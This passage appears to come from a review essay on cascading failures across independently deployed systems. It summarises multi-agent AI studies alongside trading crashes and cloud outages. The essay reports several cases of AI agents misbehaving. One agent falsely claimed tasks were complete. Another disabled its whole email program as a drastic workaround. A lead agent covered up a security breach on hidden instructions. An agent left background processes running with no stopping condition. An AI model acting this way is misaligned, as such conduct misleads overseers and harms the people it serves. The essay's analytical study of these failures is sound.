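*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the conditions of independently deployed systems. It covers more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, most with two to five agents. Each agent ran in a separate container, with its own principal, private documents, tools and login details, and could reach the others only by message. The agents used recent models from Anthropic (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) and xAI (Grok 4.6). In some scenarios the principals shared a goal, such as completing a legal file. In others their interests partly or wholly conflicted, as in a security breach investigation or a contract negotiation.

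The researchers compared what the agents told one another with logs of what they had done, and identified 20 kinds of failure in finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and acting properly for the principal. No agent in any run fetched a document again or queried a source again to check another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the rules of the exchange include a check.

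In one scenario this let an accidental error pass from one principal's agent to another's. The task was to name the winner of the 2026 World Cup final, and only one agent could reach the web. The researchers' access rules blocked two requests it made with its built-in web tool, so it told the agent asking for the result that it could not look it up. It never tried fetching a page from the command line, which worked for a different agent in another run. The researchers had not planted this false report. The team scored zero. In similar exchanges, agents agreed that nobody in the group had internet access and stopped trying.

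An agent could also detect an error and still fail to stop it. In a simulated security breach, an analyst's agent held records showing that the attack had come through the server vpn-gw-2. The lead agent had private instructions to cover up the truth and had isolated vpn-gw-1 instead. The analyst's agent objected, and its written account named the right server. But in the field for the isolated machine, it entered vpn-gw-1, the server the lead had isolated. Anyone who relied on that field alone would look at the wrong server. The lead agent's fault was deliberate, but an honest mistake could have led to the same entry.

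Many of the failures came from too little contact. Whether a lead agent asked the others for help depended mostly on whether its task named the documents they held. In one antitrust case, the lead agent wrote in its memo that nobody had provided an expert's report, although an agent on its contact list had it. In larger teams, lead agents more often filed their work before the replies had arrived. Agents therefore contacted fewer agents than they could reach, and an estimate of R based on the contact list would be too high. Less contact does not make the result more reliable, though, since the lead agent in the antitrust case made its error without input from any other agent.

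The study describes which failures occur but makes no claim about how often. Software did much of the initial sorting of the logs, and people checked the most important cases. Each company's models ran in particular agent software, so it is hard to separate the effects of the models from those of the software. In some of the legal scenarios, the agents work for the same client, which makes them more like departments of one firm than strangers. Because the documents were private by design, an agent often could not open the original, although it could have asked for it or looked for a second source.

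The lack of checking seems to conflict with the corrections that Huang and colleagues and Kim, Gu and colleagues observed, but the agents' jobs may explain the difference. Many of the teams they studied had a judge, a coordinator or a round of debate that made checking part of the work. Agents with separate principals usually weren't assigned to check one another, and did little checking on their own. If this explanation is right, independently deployed agents will catch fewer of one another's errors than a well-designed team would, even if they run on the same models.

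### Loops and tasks without an end

A fault can also spread as extra work. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents around the clock for two weeks, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a chat service, storage and control of their own virtual computers. Twenty researchers interacted with them, mostly trying to make them fail, but several cases involved requests an ordinary user might make.

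In one false alarm, two agents, Ash and Flux, kept answering each other until their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a loop on purpose. When someone asked Ash to compare notes with Flux, the conversation ended after about six minutes, even though Flux had for a while mistaken its own messages for those of a second copy of itself. The agents kept talking only when a researcher told both to answer each message with their thoughts and a further question. That exchange continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

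That is a small amount, equal to the total for about a dozen of the test runs by Kim, Gu and colleagues. Each message produced one reply, so the loop continued without growing, like a branching process with R at exactly 1. If every message had prompted two replies, the number of messages would have doubled at each step. Cemri and colleagues, whom Shapira and colleagues cite, had already found circular exchanges in seven software frameworks for teams of agents.

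The larger problem may be work that continued without anyone planning for it to. A researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch for it to go stale. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. During the nine-day exchange, Flux scheduled a check for new messages to repeat indefinitely. A researcher had asked two other agents to remember their conversations, and those agents kept files that grew with every exchange. About ten emails with 10-megabyte attachments then stopped the mail server, and no agent had warned the owner that storage use was growing.

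Each of these burdens affected only one owner's machines. If the agents of several hundred firms left such programs running on shared servers, the programs would use up the spare capacity that keeps one crash from causing the next. The experiment did not test this.

Agents sometimes responded to small obstacles with drastic actions. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that it had agreed to keep confidential, so it disabled its entire email program, without properly checking that the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. A false report of success is an obvious way for a fault to spread, since the agents in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues readily accepted one another's statements.

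These are case studies, which can show that something is possible but not how common it is. The agents also acted on their own less than their design allowed, partly because their scheduling software was faulty, so better software might produce more runaway tasks. Shapira and colleagues refer to a single owner of Ash and Flux, so although someone else requested the loop, it did not run between two principals' systems.

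### Different models with the same wrong answer

Five firms that choose their agents separately might expect the agents to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by comparing many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

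| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but choosing models from different companies reduced the overlap only a little. In the researchers' statistical model of the Helm data, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Firms that each pick one of the best models may therefore end up with agents that fail in similar ways. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

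This is common-cause failure, so a firm could cut every connection between its agent and the others without making their errors independent. The shared part may be training data, a training method or something nobody has identified. An investigator could trace the faulty update in the earlier example to a missing decimal comma in one supplier's software, but a weakness that several suppliers' models share has no single location to find.

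Shared errors also weaken checks. Suppose a firm asks two models the same four-option questions and investigates only when their answers differ. If both are wrong on 100 questions and choose their wrong answers at random, they will give the same wrong answer on about 33, and the firm will miss those errors. At the rate of agreement on Helm, it would miss 60. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

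They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a model at random to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, whereas about 0.3% would have received none if the rankings had been unrelated. Part of this overlap in rejections is reasonable, since good judges should agree that some applicants are unsuitable.

The multiple-choice figures also need caution. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models, so some agreement above chance is to be expected. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and answering exam questions is very different from running a purchasing department. Still, the result shows that having different owners, or even different suppliers, does not prove that systems' errors are independent.

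Greater capability may also make agents defer to one another. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reach almost complete agreement and hardly ever correct errors, while small models stay more independent. It attributes this to larger models writing more persuasive reasons, which the others then follow. Kim, Gu and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable models did better in every arrangement they tested. Both findings could be true, because a group can be right more often and still recover less well when it starts out wrong.

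To check whether later agents copied an error from the first agent or made the same error on their own, a researcher can run them again without the first agent's message and see whether the error disappears.

### From five agents to thousands

Small groups cannot show whether a cascade would keep growing. If R, the average number of new failures each failure causes, is 0.8, one fault leads on average to about 1.4 further failures over the next two steps. If R is 1.2, the average is about 2.6. Both totals fit within a group of five agents. The difference would be clear by the tenth step, which would average 0.1 new failures at the lower R and 6.2 at the higher, but a group of five runs out of agents long before then.

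Enlarging the teams may not help. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that turns rose faster than the number of agents, and they estimate that a team of ten would need about 157 turns for work that takes a single agent seven. A large team might use up its budget before an error had spread far. Independently deployed agents can affect one another without conversing, through a price or a public web page, which uses far less of their budgets.

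Most runs also end when the team hands in its answer, so they don't capture any harm from acting on a wrong legal memo or buying goods because of it. They also leave out later checks that could catch the fault, such as a lawyer reading the memo the next morning and asking where the expert's report is. Short runs can therefore make a fault look either less or more serious than it would be outside the laboratory.

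Experiments with planted faults can overstate or understate the damage that natural faults would do. In the main tests by Huang and colleagues, the altered agent put errors into every message, which a real agent would rarely do, and the damage was smaller when they altered fewer messages. But the model didn't produce the planted errors itself, and the other agents may be less likely to catch a natural error because they may be prone to make it too. These experiments also don't measure how often agents make errors on their own.

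A direct test would need many agents whose owners had chosen their models and instructions separately, and runs long enough for people and agents to respond. Researchers would introduce an ordinary mistake into one agent in half the runs, leave the other half alone, and compare how many failures followed. The containers that Shekkizhar and colleagues used already provide private files and separate instructions, but their study did not compare matched runs with and without a fault, so it does not show how many of the later failures would have happened anyway.

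## Trading algorithms in three market disruptions

Many firms already run their own programs in the same financial markets, much as a large test with AI agents would require. Each firm chooses and instructs its programs separately and cannot change another firm's, but all the programs react to the same prices. Exchanges record the time of every order, and after a serious disruption regulators can demand those records and publish their findings.

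The programs in the 2010, 2012 and 2022 disruptions were much simpler than today's AI agents. Most followed fixed rules for splitting an order or quoting a price. They still count as AI systems in Critch and Krueger's broad sense, and different firms had deployed them independently.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. NBC5 reported that month that the fall briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the US futures regulator (the CFTC) and the US securities regulator (the SEC). The two commissions took no position on its findings.

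The trouble began in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. Bad news about European government debt had unsettled traders all day. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund company began to sell 75,000 of the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against further losses. Reporters identified the company as Waddell & Reed. It left the sale to a program set to keep its sales at 9% of the contracts traded across the market in the previous minute. The company set no price limit and no minimum time for the sale.

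Pacing a sale by volume is usually sensible because a busy market can absorb more, but volume is only a rough sign of how many people want to buy. Some of the first buyers that afternoon were *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long. Once these programs had bought more than their owners wanted to hold, they sold, often to one another. In the 14 seconds before the lowest price, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of the total volume, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

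All this trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders pass contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the program sells 4,500, even though no more investors want to buy than before.

By 2:45:27 the E-mini had lost more than 5% in under five minutes. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets were buying the cheap futures and selling the shares in the index, or funds that held those shares, which spread the fall to the stock exchanges. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell individual shares had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far, and these now paused. Staff checked the price data for errors, and some firms stayed out of the market. The pauses protected each firm but together removed many of the remaining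 buyers. Some orders to sell at any price were then filled at a penny, against placeholder bids that firms had posted only because they were required to quote a price. According to the report, more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The futures market stopped falling when the exchange's safeguard halted trading for five seconds, and buyers then returned. Share trading took longer to recover, but by about 3 p.m. most prices were close to their levels before the plunge.

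Nothing in this account malfunctioned. The selling program did what the fund company had told it to do, so any first fault was in the instruction. Like the man who asked for the cheapest flight to Sydney, the company had not ruled out a result it did not want. It had earlier sold an equally large number of contracts in a sale that involved people and took price and time into account. That sale lasted more than five hours, while the one on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

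The company disagreed. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* quotes its statement that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily. The CFTC's chairman had also told Congress in May that nothing suggested the seller had done anything wrong by entering only sell orders.

### Rival accounts of the flash crash

CME Group, which runs the market where E-minis trade, objected to the official account. According to CME Group (2010), the fund company's orders made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. More than half of the orders went through while prices were rising again, and no other trader knew how much the company planned to sell. The group's chairman had told the Senate that May that more than 250 firms were active in the market in the hour of the crash (Duffy, 2010). If the company's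 orders were ordinary and had little effect, the crash did not start with a fault and was closer to an interaction among many nervous sellers and their programs.

CME Group had an interest in showing that its own market had worked properly. Its percentages are also a weak measure of the program's effect, because much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The joint report has a better measure, which counts investors' lasting purchases and sales. In the 13 minutes before the low, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while investors who wanted to increase theirs bought about 50,000 more than they sold. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the 80,000, which is more than the gap of 30,000 between the two groups. Other investors sold the remaining 45,000, so the program was the largest known contributor but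 far from the only one. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), who was a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit", although he also thought the program's sales had put the markets into shock.

High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records of individual trades to compare 6 May with the three days before it. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts, which traded more than 1,455,000 contracts on the day of the crash but together rarely held more than 3,000. The fund company wanted to sell 25 times that number, so these traders could not have absorbed the sale without trading very differently. The version published in 2017 reports that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

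An earlier version of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediacy ahead of others. For example, if buyers will take only ten more contracts at the current price, a fast program can sell to them first, and slower sellers must then accept a lower price. This costs the slower sellers very little on a calm day, but under heavy selling it pushes the price down faster. A firm that had tested its high-frequency program on 5 May would therefore have found nothing unusual, and a test on 6 May would have shown no change in the program. On this account, the fast programs were not themselves faulty, and the large selling program remains the likely start of the crash.

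Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, locate the weakness in the link between markets. Normally, when futures become cheaper than the matching shares, traders buy the futures and sell the shares, which gives a large seller of futures access to buyers in both markets. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this trade broke down around the time of the crash, so the seller paid an unusually high price for selling quickly. The joint report treats the same trade as the route by which the fall reached the stock exchanges. Both can be right, since a link that spreads a loss also shares it among more people, as in the bank networks that Acemoglu and his co-authors studied. If the breakdown was decisive, the first thing to fail was a link that many firms maintained for profit but none had a duty to keep open.

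In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash. He had used a program to place large orders to sell E-minis and to move or cancel them before anyone could accept them. This practice, called *spoofing*, makes other traders believe that many more sellers are waiting. According to the authorities, his false orders at times made up a fifth or more of all visible sell orders on 6 May. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

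His conviction leaves open how much his orders contributed to the crash. He had used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and he switched the main program off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall. His program did what he wanted, so his part was misuse, not a failed delegation. If his orders were decisive, the other programs resembled the agents that copied the wrong ferry time, because they acted on false information.

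These accounts partly explain different things. The joint report and the Sarao case concern where the selling pressure came from, while the two academic papers focus more on why the market could not absorb it. The missing price limit is the best candidate for a first fault, because a limit would have stopped the largest known seller as prices fell. But the same instruction might have caused no trouble in a calmer market, like the missing order limit on the pickle firm's agent. The flash crash therefore lies somewhere between a cascade and a faultless interaction, and the argument over where continues despite records of every trade.

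### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The first fault is much easier to find in the case of Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to send orders to the market. SMARS could split one customer order, such as a purchase of 1,000 shares, into several smaller ones. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that ran SMARS so that its customers could use a new service at the New York Stock Exchange, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code used the same on/off setting that had once activated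 Power Peg.

Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it from sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and did not test Power Peg again. When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders for the new service switched on the old function, which no longer stopped once it had filled an order. SMARS produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or about 19,000 for each order.

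Knight had missed several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault by causing those servers to run Power Peg as well.

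In Critch and Krueger's terms, Knight lacked comprehension because nobody knew that the old function was still active, and it lacked control because it had no procedure for disconnecting a malfunctioning system from the market. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data to quote real prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not check whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

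### Why Knight's losses stayed mostly with Knight

Knight's mistaken trades made up more than a fifth of the volume in 75 stocks and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. But the SEC order does not mention any other firm whose systems failed as a result, and the American market as a whole did not crash. The order is about Knight's breach of the rules, so this omission is only weak evidence that no other firm had trouble.

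The order doesn't explain why the damage stayed limited, but its figures suggest some reasons. By the end of the 45 minutes, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Since the purchases and sales nearly balanced, they put little pressure on the market as a whole. In 2010, by contrast, the selling hit a contract that covered 500 companies, and traders spread the fall to the individual shares. Knight's errors pushed some prices up and others down. Such changes largely cancel out in an index, so programs that trade on gaps between an index and its shares probably had much less to react to.

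Other traders could also profit by trading against the mistake. If a share jumps by 10% without any news, someone who already owns it has a reason to sell, and each sale pushes the price back towards its old level. In the flash crash, sellers could not easily tell whether the fall reflected real news from Europe, and buying as prices fell was riskier.

Most of the loss also fell on a single firm. Knight had to pay for what it had bought, so a large part of its $460 million loss became other traders' gain. The losses brought Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and a few days later a group of investors kept the firm going with $400 million in new capital. If a broker of that size had closed suddenly, its customers would have had to move their orders elsewhere, and firms that it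 owed money might have gone unpaid. The fault stopped spreading through prices within the hour, but it could still have spread through Knight's debts until the rescue.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, a mistake in London involved a program that worked as its designers intended. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a British public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The quantity field counted units of a share index, each worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

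A missing data feed helped hide the error. The screen had a box that normally showed the value of an order at the previous day's closing price. Without the feed, the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see that number for a sale of $58 million and did not check the other boxes, which showed the correct total.

The system then displayed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 visible. The trader could override most of them without scrolling down, and did so. A final window showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The shares went to a program that splits a large order into small pieces and sells them over the day.

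| What happened to the order | Number of share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Fixed limits blocked part of it at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading program did not accept a further part | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading program began to sell, then suspended | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still open to further sales when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

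In total, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended but only about 0.3% of the mistaken order. The limits stopped most of the mistake, but they applied to each company's shares separately. The limit was $2 billion per company, and the $444 billion order, split among 349 companies, averaged about $1.3 billion each, so most of the orders passed. A limit on the whole basket would have cancelled everything. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the day of the incident, but the firm had never introduced it in London. The trading program was also set to suspend sales of a share once its price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, during the turmoil at the start of the pandemic, and nobody had reviewed it since.

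An index of companies in continental Europe fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The team that usually monitored such orders was short-staffed that morning and had handed the job to another desk. While prices fell, its staff phoned colleagues and read the newswires to find out why. They did not connect the fall with the alerts about Citigroup's own orders. The trader noticed the problem on a different screen at 9:07 and cancelled the order at 9:10, 14 minutes after placing it. A monitoring team sent its first email about the incident at 9:31.

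The FCA writes that the trading incident "coincided with" the fall in European indices, but its notice does not trace how other firms' programs reacted. The timing makes it hard to believe that the two were unrelated. The sale was tiny compared with the several trillion dollars that the companies in the index were worth, so other traders must have lowered the prices at which they were willing to buy, and some may have sold as well. Since prices can fall because buyers step back, the size of the drop does not prove that one program after another failed. The case clearly shows how a first fault can reach other people through prices, but it is a much weaker example of a cascade in the strict sense.

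It is also unclear how much the cancellation helped end the fall. Prices dropped for only a few minutes, while the order stayed active for almost 14. The suspension of most of the orders may have eased the pressure on the market before the cancellation, and buyers who saw no news to justify the lower prices may have helped too.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the PRA, which supervises the soundness of British banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). The PRA found breaches of its rule on algorithmic trading and of broader rules on risk management. Its investigation covered April 2018 to May 2022, according to Mondo Visione's *The UK Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) Fines Citigroup Global Markets Limited (CGML)* (2024). Both regulators treated the incident as a failure of one firm's controls, which fits the case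 because a single limit in London would have prevented it. This approach would have been harder to apply to the flash crash, because no regulator could name one missing safeguard at one firm that would certainly have prevented it.

### From fixed rules to AI agents

These programs affected one another only through prices and volumes. An AI agent that buys jars or cloud computing based on price can disturb other firms' systems in the same way, and its owner may have as much trouble as Citigroup's staff did in recognising that the agent caused the disturbance. Limits on AI agents can also fail as they did in London. A firm might cap each purchase at $2,000 but forget that its agent can make 500 purchases in an afternoon.

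AI agents might avoid some of these mistakes. A trading program with fixed rules will try to sell $444 billion of shares if no limit forbids it, but a capable agent might ask whether the trader meant to enter that amount. But an agent could also find a plausible reason to carry on. Or it could look for another way to finish the job when a limit blocks it, as the agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues did when it had no tool for deleting an email. A fixed program cannot do that, so Citigroup's software had no way around the blocks that stopped it.

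Trading by AI agents may also be harder to investigate. Kirilenko and colleagues could compare a program's behaviour on the day of the crash with the three days before, partly because such programs behave consistently. An AI agent's behaviour can change with each message or news story it reads. An investigator would need a record of all of them to learn why the agent sold, and the firm may not have kept one.

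Markets are also unusually well organised. They resemble what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, because an exchange sets common rules and can identify its members. Exchanges can also pause trading and cancel mistaken trades. An agent that places orders through ordinary websites usually has no authority above it with these powers. Evidence from exchanges may therefore understate how far a fault would spread elsewhere. It may also overstate the danger, because few other settings connect so many programs through one price that changes within thousandths of a second.

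The three cases cannot provide a branching ratio either, because regulators investigated them for their size, and nobody knows how many similar typing errors and faulty updates died out unnoticed.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* that firms using similar AI models or data might take similar positions and then sell at the same time under stress. The simultaneous selling would be a common-cause failure at first, and could become a cascade as it pushed down prices for everyone else. The correlated errors that Kim, Garg and colleagues measured on exam questions make this somewhat more plausible.

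The committee also described a danger that fixed rules do not pose. A model that learns to make money might also learn to cause market turmoil for profit, without anyone intending it to. Such a model would be misaligned in Shah and colleagues' sense, and its actions might look much like Sarao's. The committee did not claim that this had happened.

There is little evidence about how trading firms currently use AI. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024, British financial firms said only 2% of their uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey covered finance in general, including tasks such as customer service, and it predates the agents now on sale. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, reported that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how firms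 use AI. Until regulators have better data, they will find it hard to tell how many trading firms rely on the same model.

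## Outages of shared digital services

Thousands of organisations that never trade with one another rent computing, security and email from the same few providers. After a serious failure, the provider's engineers usually publish an account based on logs that outsiders cannot see. These accounts are unusually detailed, but companies also write them to reassure customers.

Large outages hit Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare in 2025, and Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2026. Only Cloudflare's involved a machine-learning model. The others involved ordinary automation, much like the trading programs, but they show in detail how one fault can stop work at organisations that had no part in causing it.

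### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, computers could no longer find DynamoDB, a database service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to DNS, the internet system that turns a service's name into the numeric addresses of its machines.

AWS changes these addresses so often that it leaves the job to software. A program called the Planner writes lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect. AWS runs three copies so that the work continues if one breaks down. That night one Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile a faster Enactor put a much newer list in place and began to delete old ones. The slow Enactor wrote its outdated list over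 the new one, and the fast Enactor's clean-up deleted the outdated list because of its age. This left DynamoDB's record empty, and no Enactor could apply another list until engineers intervened.

Like the price loop between the two booksellers, the conflict between the Enactors arose even though each side followed its design. But AWS had designed both Enactors, and it calls the result a defect in its own system. A fresh check just before the slow Enactor wrote its list would probably have prevented the failure. The booksellers had no common designer who could have added such a check.

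The address was missing for about two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. AWS also rents out virtual machines, and a management program keeps a lease on each physical server that runs them. The program needs DynamoDB to renew the leases, so many ran out during the night. Virtual machines that were already running carried on, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When the database came back, the program had so many leases to renew at once that its attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no set procedure for it, and eventually ended it by limiting new requests and restarting the program's host machines, which emptied the queues.

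By then the system that connects new virtual machines to the network had a backlog too. Other software tested machines that had no connection yet, marked them unhealthy and took them out of service, then put them back when the next test succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the testing software, and its delays caused AWS's automatic safeguards to remove working capacity, so engineers had to turn the safeguards off.

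AWS's support site failed in a different way. Its designers had prepared it to skip an account check that didn't respond. That night the check responded with invalid answers, so the site didn't skip it and locked out legitimate customers.

Outside the company, the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, where it blocks attacks and delivers pages. A machine-learning model in the network scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot rather than a person. The model reads a file that lists its *features*, the traits of a request that it uses to score it. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

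Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change let users see details of tables that they could already use indirectly. The query that builds the feature file did not specify a database, so it now returned many entries twice. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for 200. The extra entries took the file past that limit, and the program that handles web traffic crashed.

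Visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites saw error pages. The outage disrupted thousands of websites and services, including X, according to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames Bot Management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025).

In these cases the software crashed before the model could produce a score, so the model had not misjudged anyone. But some customers were still on an older version of the traffic program, which did not crash and instead gave every request a score of zero, as if all visitors were bots. Customers who used the scores to block bots would therefore have turned away many real people, while customers who ignored the scores noticed nothing. Here a wrong output from one company's AI system fed into rules that other companies had written, like the wrong ferry time that other businesses copied. Cloudflare does not estimate how many people the rules blocked, and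 its account does not suggest that the blocking made further systems fail.

The cause was hard to recognise at first. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so some of the files generated every five minutes were good and some were bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at the same time, and the engineers suspected an attack. The status page failure turned out to be a coincidence.

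Cloudflare restored most traffic at 14:30 by sending out an earlier version of the file. A backlog of login attempts, along with repeated tries, then slowed its customer dashboard until about 15:30. Some customers may also have improvised workarounds, which can leave a firm exposed after an outage ends. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected firms, such as whether anyone had made emergency DNS changes or moved work to unapproved services, and whether there was a plan to undo this.

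### Microsoft, 12 November 2026

A year later Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams, failed for almost 24 hours. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* describes the company's preliminary report. In July, Microsoft had updated the gateway servers that direct traffic to its services to fix an earlier problem. The update contained a defect that could stall a busy server, because many processes queued for the same locked resource. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they used older, weaker hardware, on which it was less likely to appear. Microsoft rolled out the update worldwide over several weeks, and it caused no trouble for more than three months.

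Two ordinary events then exposed it. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams switched automatically from one gateway system to another, which also handled email. Microsoft regards such a switch, called a *failover*, as routine. An unrelated problem had also put nearly 14% of the gateway's servers out of service, so each remaining server had about a sixth more work. When American traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to stall. Microsoft's software redirected their users to healthy servers, which then stalled as well.

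More than 80% of the servers were unresponsive in less than two hours, according to a statement by Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna in Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*. Barriers between parts of the gateway should have contained the failure, but a separate issue disabled them. Microsoft has since published its final report, and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives the final figure as more than 80% of servers in North America, so the worldwide share may have been lower than the first statement implied.

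This outage combined a common-cause failure with a cascade. The servers all had the same flawed update, but they had run it for months, and many stalled only when they took over work from servers that had already failed.

Other organisations' mail servers added to the load from redirected traffic. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* reports that they kept resending undelivered messages, so each restored server faced a backlog as soon as it came online. Some of the restored servers stalled again. Microsoft limited certain kinds of traffic and brought services back gradually.

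During the Microsoft outage, British hospital staff switched to paper records, a judge in Manchester sent jurors home, and a sheriff's office in Colorado asked people to post bond in person. The connectors that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants use Microsoft 365 also began returning errors, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

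### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The following day, the FAA halted departures across the United States for about four hours. A contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing an old copper connection with fibre at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. According to the agency's early findings, reported in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, old equipment on the network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable. This disrupted radio and radar feeds at 17 of the 22 centres that guide planes between airports. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

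The parties agree that excess traffic overwhelmed the network but disagree about why. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes FAA head Bryan Bedford's testimony to Congress on 1 December. He said the fibre line had a fault the technician did not know about, and that the technician had trouble configuring a new router and forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals on a backup line. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent move from copper to fibre.

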